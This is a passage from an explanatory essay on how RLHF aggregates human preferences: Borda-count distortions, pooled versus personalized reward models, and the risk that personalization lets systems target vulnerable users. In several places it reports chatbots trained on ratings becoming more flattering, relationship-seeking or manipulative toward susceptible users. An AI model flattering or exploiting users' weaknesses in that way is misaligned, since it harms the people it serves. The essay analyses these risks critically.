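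The exponential result is alarming because developers normally do keep the model close to its original behaviour. It arises when users mostly compare answers with one that the original model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gives inaccurate scores to the answers the model does write. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the cause is this mismatch between the answers users compare and the answers the model writes. Without it, a version of the usual method that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to $\beta$, within a constant factor of the best possible. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The mismatch is probably small for a company that trains on ratings of its own chatbot's recent answers, but may be large for one that reuses old comparisons between other companies' models.

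These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show how much users typically lose. They also matter beyond training. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena's leaderboard fits a single set of scores to everyone's votes in the same way, so for large $\beta$ the top model could be about $\beta$ times less useful on average than one ranked below it.

### One reward for a mixed population

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single reward cannot in general reproduce the choices of a mixed population, however much data the developer has. Suppose half of users value three answers at 4, 2 and 0, with $\beta$ equal to 1, and the other half value all three equally. The first answer then beats the second 69 percent of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. A single reward that matched both figures would predict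 that the first beats the third 83 percent of the time, but it actually does so 74 percent of the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had already proved that the usual training instead produces a ranking by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, C, to the first example. The sixty rank C last, and the forty rank it between B and A. If everyone votes according to their ranking, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40 percent against A and all of them against C, an average of 70 percent, so B now ranks first.

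That is the better result for these users, but only by luck. The order of A and B now depends on C, which nobody ranks first. A also loses even though it beats each rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this failing of the Borda count. The sixty could get A back by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters have this incentive to misreport their preferences.

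The Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people want. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user choosing the length of a summary. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary wins 50.3 percent of comparisons against each of the others, even though its average value is 1.0 and theirs is 1.33.

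The ranking also changes with how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of different groups on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each pair was compared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top answer for 136, even with unlimited data.

They argue that a shared model should maximize users' average reward instead, and prove that anonymous votes are not enough to rank answers by that average. But if the developer knows which pairs of votes came from the same person, it can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct for it. It can also train a separate reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores and use the average to train one model for everyone. This requires records on the raters, who could be paid volunteers, but not on the people who later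 use the chatbot.

### A separate score for each person or group

The more direct remedy is to give different people different answers. In the first example, giving A to the sixty and B to the forty produces an average utility of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.76, compared with 0.40 from giving everyone A and 0.70 from giving everyone B. Most of the gain over giving everyone A comes from accounting for how strongly people feel, which does not require personalization.

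Personalization matters more when no single answer suits most people. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example with two equally common types of user who prefer different answers. Each user gets a value of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. Giving everyone the same answer therefore averages 0.5, while giving each user their preferred answer averages 1.

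Gârbacea argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) that cases like this are common. Beginners and experts want different explanations, and someone whose preferences on formality, detail and style are all in the minority gets a model that is wrong for them in all three ways. Gârbacea adds that the raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so many users' preferences are never collected.

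Personalized reward models have improved but are still not very accurate. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads a user's past choices, writes a description of what the user seems to want and scores new answers against it. The table shows how often this model and a pooled model of the same size identified the answer a person had preferred, which guessing would do half the time.

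| Reward model | Chatbot Arena users | PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Personalized | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Personalized, averaging many scores, some based on similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

PRISM contains ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The test used a selection of these ratings that was especially suitable for personalization, so the advantage over the pooled model may be smaller elsewhere. Three earlier personalized methods scored 57 to 58 percent in the same tests, well below the pooled model. Accuracy was almost the same when Zhang and colleagues gave every group of similar users equal weight, so small groups did not lose out.

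*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of good answers that differed mainly in whether they met one person's stated needs. The best score in any subject area was 75.94 percent, from a model that had not seen the user's profile, so general ideas of a good answer account for much of what looks like personal taste. None of the models trained specifically for personalization scored above 68 percent.

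Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test, *PRISM-X*, by inviting PRISM participants back after two years. In it, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One was generic, one received a written description of the user, one was trained on everyone's ratings, and one was trained on the same ratings with an adjustment for each person. People preferred the two versions trained on ratings, but adjusting for each person added only a little. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already personalize to some extent, because different people ask different things. Training on ratings also made the chatbot's replies more flattering and more geared toward forming a relationship with the user.

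A developer can also personalize by group. Brodkey and colleagues give a method that learns from one comparison per user and achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning with a single rule for everyone. The amount of data the method needs grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group shrinks, so it suits broad groups.

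### The means of targeting comes back

Giving each person their own reward model removes the protection that popularity ranking gives people with rare weaknesses. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which tailors answers to a profile of each user's values, concedes that the potential for persuasion is "inseparable from the personalization capability itself". The paper concludes that companies must add safeguards when they deploy such a system, such as telling users when content is tailored to their values. Such warnings made almost no difference in the political advertising experiments described earlier.

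The average-utility calculations do not answer this objection, because they treat a strong preference as evidence that an answer is very valuable to someone. Suppose B is an alarming answer about headaches and the forty are anxious people who can't resist it. They would vote the same way, and a method that gave more weight to strong preferences would serve them worse than a plain count. A personalized reward model would learn to favor alarming answers only for them.

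There is some evidence that personalization causes more ordinary harms. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods and found that personalization could make models up to 20 percent less safe. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which personalized models made people more selective about the information they saw.

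Effects on users themselves are less clear. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions had access to earlier conversations or details from a survey, and others had neither. Most changes, including in how close people felt to the chatbot, came from repeated use more than from personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Five days is short for a test of dependence, and these chatbots had instructions not to heighten emotions, which a company trying to maximize engagement might leave out.

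Supporters of personalization have three main replies. One is to limit what a system may adapt to. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes letting systems learn someone's preferred tone, length or format fairly freely, but requiring stronger consent and controls for health, politics, religion, emotional states and signs of vulnerability. This would rule out the most obvious targeting, but it is hard to enforce because harmless facts can stand in for sensitive ones, as favourite colours did in the simulated therapy experiment.

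Another reply is to give users control. The same paper says people should be able to inspect, correct, delete or limit what a system stores about them. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues also preferred systems that ask what they want to systems that infer it from their history or demographics. This control depends on how the system stores the profile. P-GenRM writes its description in plain language, so a user could check it, but the individual adjustment in PRISM-X is a list of learned numbers that would mean nothing to the person it describes. Control also helps less when people want what harms them. Someone who enjoys flattery, for example, has no reason to delete the record of that preference.

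The third reply is to set shared rules that no profile can override. Gârbacea calls this bounded personalization and considers the risk of manipulation manageable within it. In its simplest form, the system picks the answer $y$ with the highest personal reward $r_u(x,y)$ from a set $S(x)$ of answers that would be acceptable for anyone:

$$y^*_u=\arg\max_{y\in S(x)} r_u(x,y)$$

If the alarming answer is outside $S(x)$, approval from anxious users can't get it selected. This is the best of the three replies, because it doesn't depend on recognizing who is vulnerable or on vulnerable people protecting themselves. But the developer has to recognize harmful answers, which the filter in the simulated booking task often failed to do. An answer can also be acceptable once but harmful when a user gets it every night, and a rule that checks one answer at a time would not detect this.

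### When to pool

A pooled score is the safer default when there is a right answer or when a strong preference may be a symptom. Users who disagree about whether a medicine is safe don't each need an answer that suits them. Shirali and colleagues say that one shared model may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual preference. Pooling also does little harm when both sides have mild preferences. Where a single answer suits most people reasonably well, the PRISM-X result suggests that training on the ratings of a diverse group captures most of the benefit of personalization without a profile of each user.

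Pooling approval into one score wrongs a minority when the majority outvotes their real need to avoid a slight inconvenience. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose including a paragraph about the grant lowers utility by 0.05 for each of 80 richer students, and leaving it out lowers utility by 0.9 for each of 20 poorer students. Leaving it out wins by 80 votes to 20 but does 4.5 times as much total harm as including it.

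The chatbot could correct this without a profile of the user, by mentioning the grant to everyone or asking whether cost is a concern. But to see the need for this, the developer has to know which ratings came from poorer students, or at least how much the paragraph mattered to the people who wanted it. Asking raters how strongly they prefer one answer would help, although they could exaggerate.

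When one answer won't suit everyone, as with a beginner and an expert, users can usually say what they need. A company that relies on what they say gives up some convenience, but it has much less to exploit than one that infers a profile from everything a person has approved of.

The hardest cases are strong preferences that could come from either a need or a weakness. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night may be getting help that is hard to find elsewhere, or may be becoming dependent on the chatbot. The person's ratings could be identical in both cases, so a developer cannot tell which it is from either a pooled score or a personal one.
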